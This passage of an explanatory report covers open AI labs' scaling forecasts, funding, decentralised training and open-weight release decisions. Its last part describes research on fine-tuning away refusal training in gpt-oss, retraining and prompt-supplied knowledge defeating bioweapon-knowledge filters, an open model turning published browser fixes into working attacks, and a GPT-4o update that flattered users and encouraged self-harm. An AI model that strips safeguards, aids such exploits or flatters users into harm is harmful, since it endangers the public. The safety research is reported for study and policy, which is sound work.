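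2. Compare the losses. A model that is too small can't make use of all its text, and one that is too large gets too little text, so the lowest loss lies somewhere in between.
3. Repeat this for other budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and fit a curve through the lowest losses.
4. Extend the curve to the budget of the large run and publish the forecast before training it.

Such curves usually have this form:

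L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

*L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute. *E* is the minimum loss, which more compute cannot lower because text is never perfectly predictable. *A* and α are estimated from the small runs. If α were 0.1, using 300 times as much compute would shrink the gap between *L* and *E* by about 43%.

The curve is only useful if Marin trains the large model as well as the small ones. A badly chosen learning rate would put the result above the curve, and nobody can afford to try many rates at full size. The recipe therefore calculates the rate. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the formula for Marin's mixture-of-experts models:

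learning rate = 0.087571 × T^(−0.3461) × H^(−0.3448) × √B

*T* is the total number of training tokens, *H* is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and *B* is the number of tokens per step. For the 535-billion-parameter run, *T* is 18 trillion, *H* is 6,144 and *B* is 46.1 million, which gives a learning rate of about 0.00076 for the parts of the model trained with the Adam optimiser. Most of the large blocks of weights use another optimiser at 13/3 of that rate, or about 0.0033.

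The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the model's final loss was within 0.2% of the published forecast, which extrapolated 300 times beyond the fitted runs.

Marin also forecasts test scores, using the probability that models give to the right answer. Models trained with fewer than about 10²¹ operations answer many questions no better than chance, so their scores contain little information, but this probability still improves smoothly. Marin extrapolates it and then uses results from other developers' models to convert it into a score.

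### The 129-billion-parameter run and Snowball

Delphi's models use all their parameters for every token. In spring 2026 Marin tried forecasting the loss of a mixture-of-experts model, which had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Training it on a trillion tokens again took about 10²³ operations. Before training began, the team forecast a loss of 2.252. Liang (2026) announced the forecast that May in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Surya Dantuluri, who republished Liang's post, wrote that the run had beaten the forecast, and Hall put the result within 1% of it. Together these statements imply a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25.

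A 1% error in the forecast matters because loss changes slowly at this scale. If doubling the compute lowered the loss by 3.4%, a plausible rate, then a 1% reduction would take about 22% more compute. The forecast was still accurate enough for the team to conclude that the design worked. Hall estimates that this design reached a given loss with 6.7 times less computation than Delphi's. The practical speedup was smaller, at 3.6 times, because Google's older TPUs ran the new design less efficiently.

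Marin then trained Snowball, which has 67 billion parameters, of which only 2 billion are active, on 10 trillion tokens. It too came within 1% of its target, with no loss spikes. Feuer reports that the base model beat Marin 32B on the tests published with the older model, with a tenth of the training compute.

Marin estimates that the finished Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and level with OpenAI's gpt-oss. Snowball's average rank on Marin's tests was 8.13 and that of gpt-oss was 8.93, where lower is better, but a difference of less than 4.14 is not statistically significant. Gpt-oss was nearly 15 months old by then, which matches the upper end of the estimate.

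Marin calculated this lag itself, though it published the testing rules so that others could check the figure. The comparison covers only small open-weight models, not the strongest closed ones. In a separate comparison that adjusts for training compute, Snowball ranked first, but its lead over the next model was not statistically significant. Feuer cautions that the method used for this second comparison is immature.

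### Designing the 535-billion-parameter run

Marin began its largest run in August 2026, on 768 Nvidia GB200 processors supported by a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. Pretraining covered 18 trillion tokens and finished on 5 November, almost four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced.

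Dial explains the design mostly in terms of risk. The hardware had arrived in July, and the team wanted the best model it could finish by December. Each week it asked whether to keep making the code faster or to launch. The team stayed close to the designs of the 129-billion-parameter model and Snowball because both had trained without spikes, and that evidence would not have applied to a very different architecture. Dial also wanted a conventional base so that later experiments with reinforcement learning could use other groups' findings.

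The main features follow from this:

| Feature | Choice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 384 in each layer, of which 8 process a given token, plus 2 that process every token | A large model at a low cost per token |
| Compression | Halve the list of numbers for each token before sending it to the experts | Less traffic between processors |
| Attention | Three layers limited to the latest 2,048 tokens for every one that covers the whole text | Cheaper processing of long documents |
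| Shape | 48 layers, each 6,144 numbers wide | A shallow, wide model |
| Stability | QK-Norm and z-loss | Prevent the failures of earlier runs |

In the month before launch, the team used the new machines as heavily as it could to find unanticipated problems. In about one run in ten, a faulty calculation made the size of the final layer collapse at roughly one step in 10,000. Another test examined the layer that turns tokens into numbers at different learning rates. At the planned rate, the largest jump in that layer's gradient (the calculated correction to its weights) was about six times the median. Raising the rate by a fifth increased this to about 60 times, and by two-fifths to about 700. The layer had seemed stable at the planned rate but had almost no margin for error. Marin fixed both problems before the run.

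### When experts receive too many tokens

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model sit on different processors, and the routing component may send far more tokens to some than to others. If a batch has 4,800 tokens and each goes to 8 of 384 experts, the average expert receives 100. If the program reserves space for 125 tokens per expert and 150 arrive at one, it has to drop 25. A dropped token skips that expert and continues with the output of the others, so it gets less computation than intended. Reserving more space avoids this but wastes memory and time on experts that don't fill it.

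Marin reduced the imbalance by adjusting the routing scores so that each expert is chosen for a similar share of tokens. The team also worked on "dropless" code, which Hall credits partly to Mark Muchane, who had joined only weeks before launch. Dial's chart of the run marks a switch to a "ragged" exchange, in which processors can send batches of unequal size. This removes the need for fixed spaces of equal size, and so probably removes the main reason for dropping tokens.

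The chart shows four more changes during the run. Marin updated the data mixture, later moved to a second mixture, and lengthened the passages the model processed, first from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. Marin was still changing a model during training, as it had with the 8-billion-parameter one, but planned changes had replaced most of the emergency repairs.

### What the public forecast can show

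Before pretraining ended, Marin published a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources. It based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Two weeks into training, Hall described the run as "almost boringly well" behaved and in line with predictions. But the forecast was for the finished model, so these early results couldn't show whether it was right. Anyone can check by comparing the final Paloma score in the public training log with the forecast in the GitHub issue.

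Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run. If the model did better than forecast, either the improvements worked or the curve was too pessimistic, and it would be impossible to tell which from the score alone. A clearly worse result would be more informative, since it would mean that the curve had failed or that something had gone wrong in training.

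A model's Paloma score can also worsen because of formatting, without the model becoming less capable. During the 8-billion-parameter run, the loss on some Paloma texts rose after a change in the learning-rate schedule. The team eventually found that those texts ended with a space, unlike the training data. A fixed test is still better than training loss for this purpose, because changing the data mixture is enough to change the training loss.

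### Compute compared with closed models

The usual rule of thumb puts the run at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³)). Closed labs rarely publish their figures, so the comparison uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Compared with Marin 535B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | One-eighth |
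| Marin 8B | 6.1 × 10²³ | One-quarter |
| Marin 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | One-half |
| Marin 535B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Equal |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 times |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 200 times |

Open Athena said the run was the largest open and live one in history and was approaching the frontier. It used far less training compute than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The run took about 11 weeks. At the same speed, Marin's 768 processors would have needed nearly two years to match GPT-4's training compute, and more than 40 years to match that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025.

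The jump from 32 billion to 535 billion parameters also overstates Marin's growth, because the new model used only about twice as much compute as the old one. But Snowball had already beaten Marin 32B with a tenth of the compute, so better methods may have brought the 535-billion-parameter model closer to GPT-4 than it appears in the table.

### The weights and the safety review

Marin normally publishes its models, and Open Athena lists weights, training checkpoints and code among what the project provides. But the launch announcement gives no release date for the 535-billion-parameter model's weights and describes no safety review.

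Marin's openness about training doesn't fill that gap. The Paloma forecast measures how well the model predicts text, which is weak evidence of whether it could help someone break into a computer. A base model also has no training in refusing harmful requests. Marin's notes on Delphi state that those models have had no safety alignment, and Dial describes the 535-billion-parameter model as a base for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If Marin released the base weights, a useful review would have to measure what the model can do, because the model would have no refusal training to test.

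Some of that work could start before training. Delphi already uses much smaller models to forecast coding and arithmetic scores, and the same method might give rough warning of more dangerous skills. Marin could then use the GitHub issue that announces a run to state which test results would lead it to withhold the weights.

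## How open labs get computers, money and staff, 2022 to 2026

Marin trained its 535-billion-parameter model on processors a foundation paid for. Earlier open labs also relied on gifts, because they gave away what a company would sell. Volunteers can do much of the work on a small model, but a large one needs expensive hardware and experienced people to look after it for months.

### EleutherAI becomes an employer

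In early 2023 EleutherAI turned its Discord community into a non-profit institute. It announced that more than 20 regular contributors were now doing research full-time. Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit ran the institute, and Connor Leahy joined its board after stepping down as a leader.

Biderman told The NonProfit Times that a formal organisation could employ people and take on longer projects than volunteers could sustain. Purohit said that non-profit status had also let the group accept money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists four more funders: the GPU rental companies CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman. Several of these companies stood to gain if more people used open models.

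Leahy and Sid Black had left to found Conjecture, and other members also started their own organisations. Louis Castricato started CarperAI, which worked on training models from human preferences, and Tanishq Abraham started MedARC, which applied large models to medicine.

EleutherAI stayed small, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put its annual budget at under $3 million, about half of what DeepSeek claimed to have spent on training one model. By then its funders included the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network. A prominent venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its non-profit status, and Biderman declined. Foundations still worried that it would give up that status, and kept asking her how they could know that EleutherAI would not "pull an OpenAI", since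 OpenAI had also started as a non-profit. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired away her staff for three or four times the pay.

EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, fewer than the 20 or more full-time researchers it announced in 2023. About a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators work with them. EleutherAI still keeps its Discord server public and makes little distinction there between employees and volunteers, but it asks people who are there to learn about AI research to mostly observe.

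That left newcomers without an obvious way in, so EleutherAI set up the Summer of Open AI Research, a five-week online programme with experienced mentors. The idea came from a chat in the server's off-topic channel, and the first edition ran in August 2025 with no budget. The organisers expected about 100 applications. According to EleutherAI's May 2026 retrospective, they received more than 500 and accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 participants were still active at the end. The work led to at least four workshop papers, and most of the participants involved had not published before.

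Keeping 70% of unpaid participants for five weeks is impressive, although EleutherAI expected to keep a smaller share the next year. The papers cover subjects such as continuing piano pieces and compressing audio, which small teams can study without a large cluster. The programme trains researchers, but it doesn't show that volunteers could run another project on the scale of GPT-NeoX-20B.

### Where the computers come from

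Open labs have had four main sources of computing:

| Source | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Company loans and donations | Google's TPUs for EleutherAI and Marin, CoreWeave's GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B | The company decides how much to lend and when |
| Public supercomputers | Jean Zay for BLOOM, Oak Ridge machines for EleutherAI | Labs must apply for time and share the machine |
| Government and company award | $152 million for Ai2 | Large for a non-profit, small beside closed labs' spending |
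| Private foundation | Huang Foundation's gift to Marin | Depends on a few donors |

Company donations are the oldest of these, and donors often get something in return. EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B a week before it released the weights, and directed people who wanted to try the model in the meantime to a new hosted service from its donor CoreWeave and another company, Anlatan.

Biderman argued for public supercomputers in a statement to a US Senate forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. At the time, EleutherAI, LAION and the Canadian institute Mila held what she called the only major grant for advancing AI on the US government's largest supercomputer. EleutherAI had taught staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory about large language models and helped them prepare the Summit and Frontier supercomputers to train them. Biderman said no American academic institution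 had yet trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. She credited those countries' spending on computers for researchers and asked for more money for the National AI Research Resource, an American programme with a similar purpose.

In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to Ai2's project Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) gives Nvidia's share as $77 million, which leaves about $75 million from the NSF. The first new cluster, built from Nvidia's B300 systems, came online in May 2026. The award averages about $30 million a year, less than a third of what OpenAI had spent on training a single model by early 2025, according to the Chronicle.

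Ai2 also estimates that, in some cases, 82% of a training effort goes on exploratory work and 18% on the final model. At that rate, a lab needs about five and a half times as much computing as its final run uses, and a donor who pays only for that run covers less than a fifth of the total. BigScience's emissions figures for BLOOM also suggest that the final run accounts for only part of a project's computing.

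Ai2 argues that publishing its exploratory experiments makes each hour of computing more valuable, because other labs don't have to repeat them. This is plausible, but the saving depends on other labs using the findings. Marin, for instance, knew of Ai2's remedy for loss spikes but at first left it out of its 32-billion-parameter model.

The Huang Foundation bought about $108.3 million of computing from CoreWeave in 2026 for universities and non-profit research institutes, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋辞任英伟达CEO 夫妇92亿美元慈善基金会管理安排受关注* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the New York Times. The report does not give a figure for Marin. At a hypothetical price of $5 per processor per hour, 11 weeks on Marin's 768 processors would cost about $7 million. That is more than twice EleutherAI's annual budget, and it excludes the earlier trial runs.

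Open Athena covers the separate cost of Marin's engineers. David Siegel, Jeff Hammerbacher, Mike Abbott and Jared Crooks founded Open Athena in 2024 to bring frontier AI to universities. Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin trained its models on Google's TPUs, so the project has at least shown that it can move between two companies' chips.

### Ai2 loses its chief executive and much of the Olmo team

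Ai2 had about 200 staff and more money than EleutherAI, but it could not keep the people who built its best-known models. In March 2026 its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced he was leaving after two and a half years. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money.

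By May at least ten former Ai2 staff, including Farhadi, had joined Microsoft. GeekWire reported that the others were chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, research leaders Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, and the core of the Olmo team, including Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld. They joined Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman's group, which was building in-house models to reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI.

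Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that Ai2 used to receive an overall annual budget but now had to submit proposals, and that this change had contributed to the departures. A lab that applies for money project by project may find it harder to promise researchers the computing power for their next model. The foundation said that Ai2's work and mission remained the same.

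Nathan Lambert, who led much of Olmo's post-training, left too. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he had nearly taken an industry job himself and did not blame anyone who did. He saw scientists' difficulty in finding support for work aimed at the public good as a systemic problem. He had been unable to start another large post-training project after Olmo 3, and thought fully open post-training methods were about as far behind as they had ever been. He planned to keep working on open models elsewhere.

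Ai2 described the exits as "a small number of departures" and said its mission had not changed. Hilf said work on Olmo would continue and all programmes planned for 2026 had full funding. Noah Smith, who leads the NSF project, stayed, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to lead its research. He said the team's plans included new architectures, larger pretraining runs and reinforcement learning.

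Ai2 kept releasing Olmo models. Olmicro, released in November 2026, is a useful research suite, but its largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for Olmo 3. It therefore can't show whether the rebuilt team could produce a competitive large model. The ten people who went to Microsoft were only about 5% of Ai2's staff, but the institute depended on them heavily. Anyone can still use the data, code and checkpoints Ai2 published, but Microsoft gained the people who knew how to make the next version.

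### Depending on the companies they are meant to balance

*Open for Business*, a 2023 paper on the politics of open AI, questions whether openness can weaken large companies' control of the field. It argues that people wrongly expect AI to repeat the success of open source software. A programmer can improve most software on an ordinary computer, but large AI systems need costly resources that a few companies control. The paper accepts that opening a finished model has the benefit of letting more people use and study it, but this does not give them the means to build the next one.

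Nvidia illustrates the problem. It sells the chips that Ai2 and Marin now use, and it pays for half of Ai2's NSF project. Temkin and Davis report in *Jensen Huang’s departure blasts big hole in AI startup funding* that Nvidia also invested in CoreWeave and Lambda. Both companies helped to fund EleutherAI. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, where open labs publish most of their models.

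In late 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it feared that such a powerful investor could sway its decisions, Alliancy's *L'open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?* reports. Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026) gives the chief executive's reasons for later selling the company to Nvidia. Delangue thought open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed more resources and visibility as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. He and his two co-founders, including Thomas Wolf, who had helped to start BigScience, agreed to join Nvidia.

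Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting every model developer and other companies' chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) quotes his assurance that nobody would need Nvidia's computers to use the site. According to Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face*, Tobias Mann of The Register found this insufficient because Nvidia could keep the site open to everyone and still favour its own chips through better documentation, earlier compatibility, greater visibility or subsidised computing. Regulators would find such favouritism harder to detect than a ban on competitors.

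In a filing to the US financial regulator, Nvidia said it expects the growth of open models to increase demand for its products, and complained that other companies are lobbying for laws against these models. It therefore has commercial reasons to support open models in general, which helps to explain why it would want to keep the site open. But its interests differ from those of open labs over which chips the labs use, and possibly over research that would let people manage with fewer chips.

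Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval. Reuters reported in October that the US Department of Justice had opened a competition investigation, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*

Open labs have responded to the criticism in different ways. EleutherAI refused the venture capital and mostly stopped trying to build the largest models, which protects its independence but leaves those models to others. Biderman argues that the public needs experts who know how to develop AI but have no financial stake in its success. She also wants governments to pay for more computers. Labs that used them would depend on a government's priorities instead of a company's, though public machines already serve many competing research groups.

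Open Athena takes the other side of this trade-off. It says scientists can fully understand AI only by building and studying state-of-the-art models, and that most universities and non-profits can't get enough computing power to do so without gifts like the Huang Foundation's. If so, refusing such gifts would leave that research mostly to companies.

The history of open labs supports the criticism that donors influence their work more strongly on scale and timing than on content. EleutherAI could not train GPT-NeoX-20B until CoreWeave provided GPUs, but CoreWeave wanted the weights published. Marin publishes its failures whoever pays for the hardware. A donor's influence may be harder to see when a lab never proposes a project because nobody would fund it.

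### Jensen Huang's resignation

Open labs have relied on donated computing, public grants and sponsors. CoreWeave supplied the GPUs that EleutherAI used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022. The BigScience workshop trained BLOOM that year on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with a compute grant worth about €3 million. In March 2023, EleutherAI formed a non-profit institute, which let it employ staff who had previously volunteered. Its backers included Hugging Face, Stability AI, Lambda Labs, Canva and the investor Nat Friedman.

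The timing was fortunate for Marin, which had finished pretraining the 535-billion-parameter model a week earlier. The gift also came from the family's foundation, not from Nvidia. As of mid-November, the foundation had announced no change to its managers or planned donations. In *What will become of Jensen and Lori Huang’s San Francisco philanthropy?*, a foundation professional told Pho that the foundation would have to honour existing commitments even if control of it changed.

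Later gifts are less certain. Huang and his wife Lori are the foundation's only officers, so its priorities depend on them. At the end of 2024, about $8.6 billion of its $9.2 billion in net assets was in shares. Its grants rose from $14 million in 2020 to $126 million in 2024. Pho attributes this to the rise in Nvidia's share price, which raised the minimum the foundation had to give away each year. A long fall in the price would lower that minimum.

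Nvidia's support for open AI could also shrink. Investors told Temkin and Davis that Huang had personally made most of the big decisions to fund start-ups, and one expected Kress to be more cautious. They were talking about start-ups, not non-profit labs. In ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia*, Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, said that open source needed Nvidia and other companies that benefit from it to keep paying. Delangue promised that Hugging Face would continue its work whoever led Nvidia. None of these reports identifies an open lab that has lost money because of the resignation.

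### Training on scattered machines

Some groups have tried to avoid needing a single large cluster by pooling machines in different places. The main obstacle is slow communication between the machines. In ordinary training, each machine can hold a copy of the model and process different text, but after every step the machines must average their corrections to the weights. Fast cables make this easy inside a data centre, but machines connected over the internet spend most of their time waiting for the corrections to arrive.

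Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works in rounds:

1. Every machine starts with the same weights.
2. Each trains on its own share of the text for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. Each calculates how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
4. The machines average these movements, update the shared weights and begin again.

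Without an extra momentum term, which carries part of the previous rounds' movement forward, the update is:

θ_new = θ_old − η × average of (θ_old − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is a weight on machine *i* at the end of the round, and η sets how far the shared weight moves. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two machines finish with 0.90 and 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08, so with η at 0.7 the new shared weight is 1.00 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.944.

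The saving comes from communicating less often. Take a model with 10 billion parameters and corrections that need two bytes each. Every exchange then sends 20 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 0.125 gigabytes a second, so sending the corrections takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds, the figures are:

| How often machines communicate | Calculation between exchanges | Sending time | Share of time spent waiting |
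|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 94% |
| Every 100 steps | 1,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 14% |
| Every 100 steps, with one-byte corrections | 1,000 seconds | 80 seconds | 7% |
| Every 500 steps | 5,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 3% |

This example assumes the machines send and receive at the same time. Inside a data centre with a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, the same 20 gigabytes would take 0.4 seconds to send, so the machines could easily communicate after every step.

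If the copies wait longer between exchanges, they drift apart, and their average may be worse than a model trained in the usual way. Douillard and colleagues found no such drop in quality with eight groups of machines that communicated 500 times less often, but their models had at most 400 million parameters.

Prime Intellect, a start-up, tested the method at a larger scale. In November 2024 it completed INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by machines on three continents. The machines communicated every 100 steps and compressed each number from four bytes to one, which reduced the traffic about 400-fold. Prime Intellect reported that they spent 83% of their time calculating when spread across continents and 96% when they were all in the United States. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly as many as GPT-NeoX-20B and one-fortieth as many as Marin's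 largest model.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, with reinforcement learning on scattered machines. Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pretraining does, because most of the work is generating answers. A machine can download the latest weights, write many answers on its own and send back only text. The 32-billion-parameter model started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and improved on it only slightly in mathematics and coding. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster of 512 GPUs.

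Nous Research, another start-up, built a network called Psyche that uses a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to coordinate the participants. Its software communicates after each step but sends only a small, compressed part of each correction. In May 2025 Nous began training a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience and planned to use 20 trillion tokens. That would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice Marin's largest run. In December Nous released Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-parameter model. It had post-trained one version over Psyche and another in the usual way, and reported that the Psyche version did better. ByteDance, a Chinese company, developed the base model, so Hermes 4.3 doesn't show that the network can pretrain a competitive model.

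Open groups still have to buy or borrow good hardware. With DiLoCo, every site must hold a complete copy of the model. Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 160 gigabytes for INTELLECT-1 and more than 8,000 gigabytes for a model of Marin's size. The scattered machines are therefore mostly data-centre servers, and many contain Nvidia's chips. Pooling them reduces a lab's dependence on any one donor more than its dependence on Nvidia.

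Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the training compute of the largest runs at closed labs. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier. At those rates the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years, but the decentralised projects are unlikely to keep growing that fast. They started from almost nothing and could grow quickly by adding a few servers. To keep up the pace, they would soon need as much hardware as a large company owns.

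## Deciding whether to release weights, 2023 to 2026

A lab that has trained a model must decide whether to publish the weights, and it can't undo publication. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but existing copies would keep working.

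Many of a closed lab's safeguards also depend on the lab running the model. The lab can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban customers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. A lab can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could still do as well as before on GPQA, a science test. Researchers have designed training methods to resist such tampering, but Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack them, even the best fail after several hundred steps of retraining.

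### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. The table shows how they applied their six-step test to the use of AI to find security flaws in software.

| Step | Question | Answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might misuse the model, and how? | Hackers, small groups or governments could search software for flaws to exploit |
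| 2. Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools and need to find only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layered security, defenders' own searches and rewards for reporting flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known successful attacks. Closed models are easier to monitor, but their developers may not recognise misuse |
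| 5. New defences | How easily can defenders respond? | They can use the same models to find flaws and detect attacks |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the tools and invest in using them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users had already fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, and many of these models could run on a phone or laptop. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed every step.

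The 25 authors include Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Percy Liang of Marin, so people with a stake in open releases helped write the test. The authors acknowledged that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The assumption that defenders will stay ahead on software flaws needs revisiting. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from 29 October 2026 on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This is slightly different from finding an unknown flaw, since a published fix helps to show where the flaw is. But it still undermines the assumption, because having the same model doesn't help a user who is waiting for the update.

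An assessor completing the fourth step today would need to know whether closed models could do the same work and how reliably their developers would stop it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a proposal from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that a safe release depends on both the model and the ecosystem around it. In this case, browser developers could also reduce the risk by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

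The baseline for marginal risk also rises with every release. EleutherAI argued in 2021 that its models were safe because GPT-3 already existed. If ten developers each release a model 3% more capable than the last, each adds little, but together they raise capability by 34%. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump, so developers should consider absolute risk as well.

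### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Because refusal training is so easy to undo, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its filter has two stages:

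1. A language model lists key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. A program searches the training text for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass at this point.
2. A smaller model, trained to distinguish threat-related biology from other text, reads the remaining documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

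The second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the language model. The strictest version of the filter skipped this stage and removed every document that failed the keyword search: 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the second stage only in the final phase and removed about 5% of that phase's documents.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, used the same architecture as Pythia, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 40% of what GPT-NeoX-20B needed.

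The team measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a harder version, in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering caused no measurable loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

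The researchers next tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid that protection, but not the protection from filtering.

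Ten thousand steps of retraining is still a small obstacle for an attacker. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $136 at a hypothetical $4 per processor per hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable text would be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

For the same reason, the team did not publish the documents its filter had removed, although EleutherAI normally releases its training data. Withholding them probably offers limited protection. The original web collection and the filtering code are both public, so a capable outsider could reconstruct much of the missing text.

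The filter also fails when the prompt supplies the missing knowledge. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model's help to read it. This is less reassuring for complicated tasks, where knowing what to look for is part of the skill. Casper and colleagues expected a model with knowledge of a subject to be better at searching for information about it than a model without that knowledge, just as human experts search better than non-experts, but they knew of no direct test with large models.

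Filtering training data also does not work for every kind of harm. In earlier studies, removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer, perhaps because a model can be abusive without any specialised knowledge. Hacking knowledge is also difficult to filter out, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

OpenAI had less success filtering biology data. It removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been halved. Half of a large dataset may still contain most of the facts a model needs. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of those facts, but their models were much weaker than others of similar size, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a more capable model.

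### Testing the model an attacker would make

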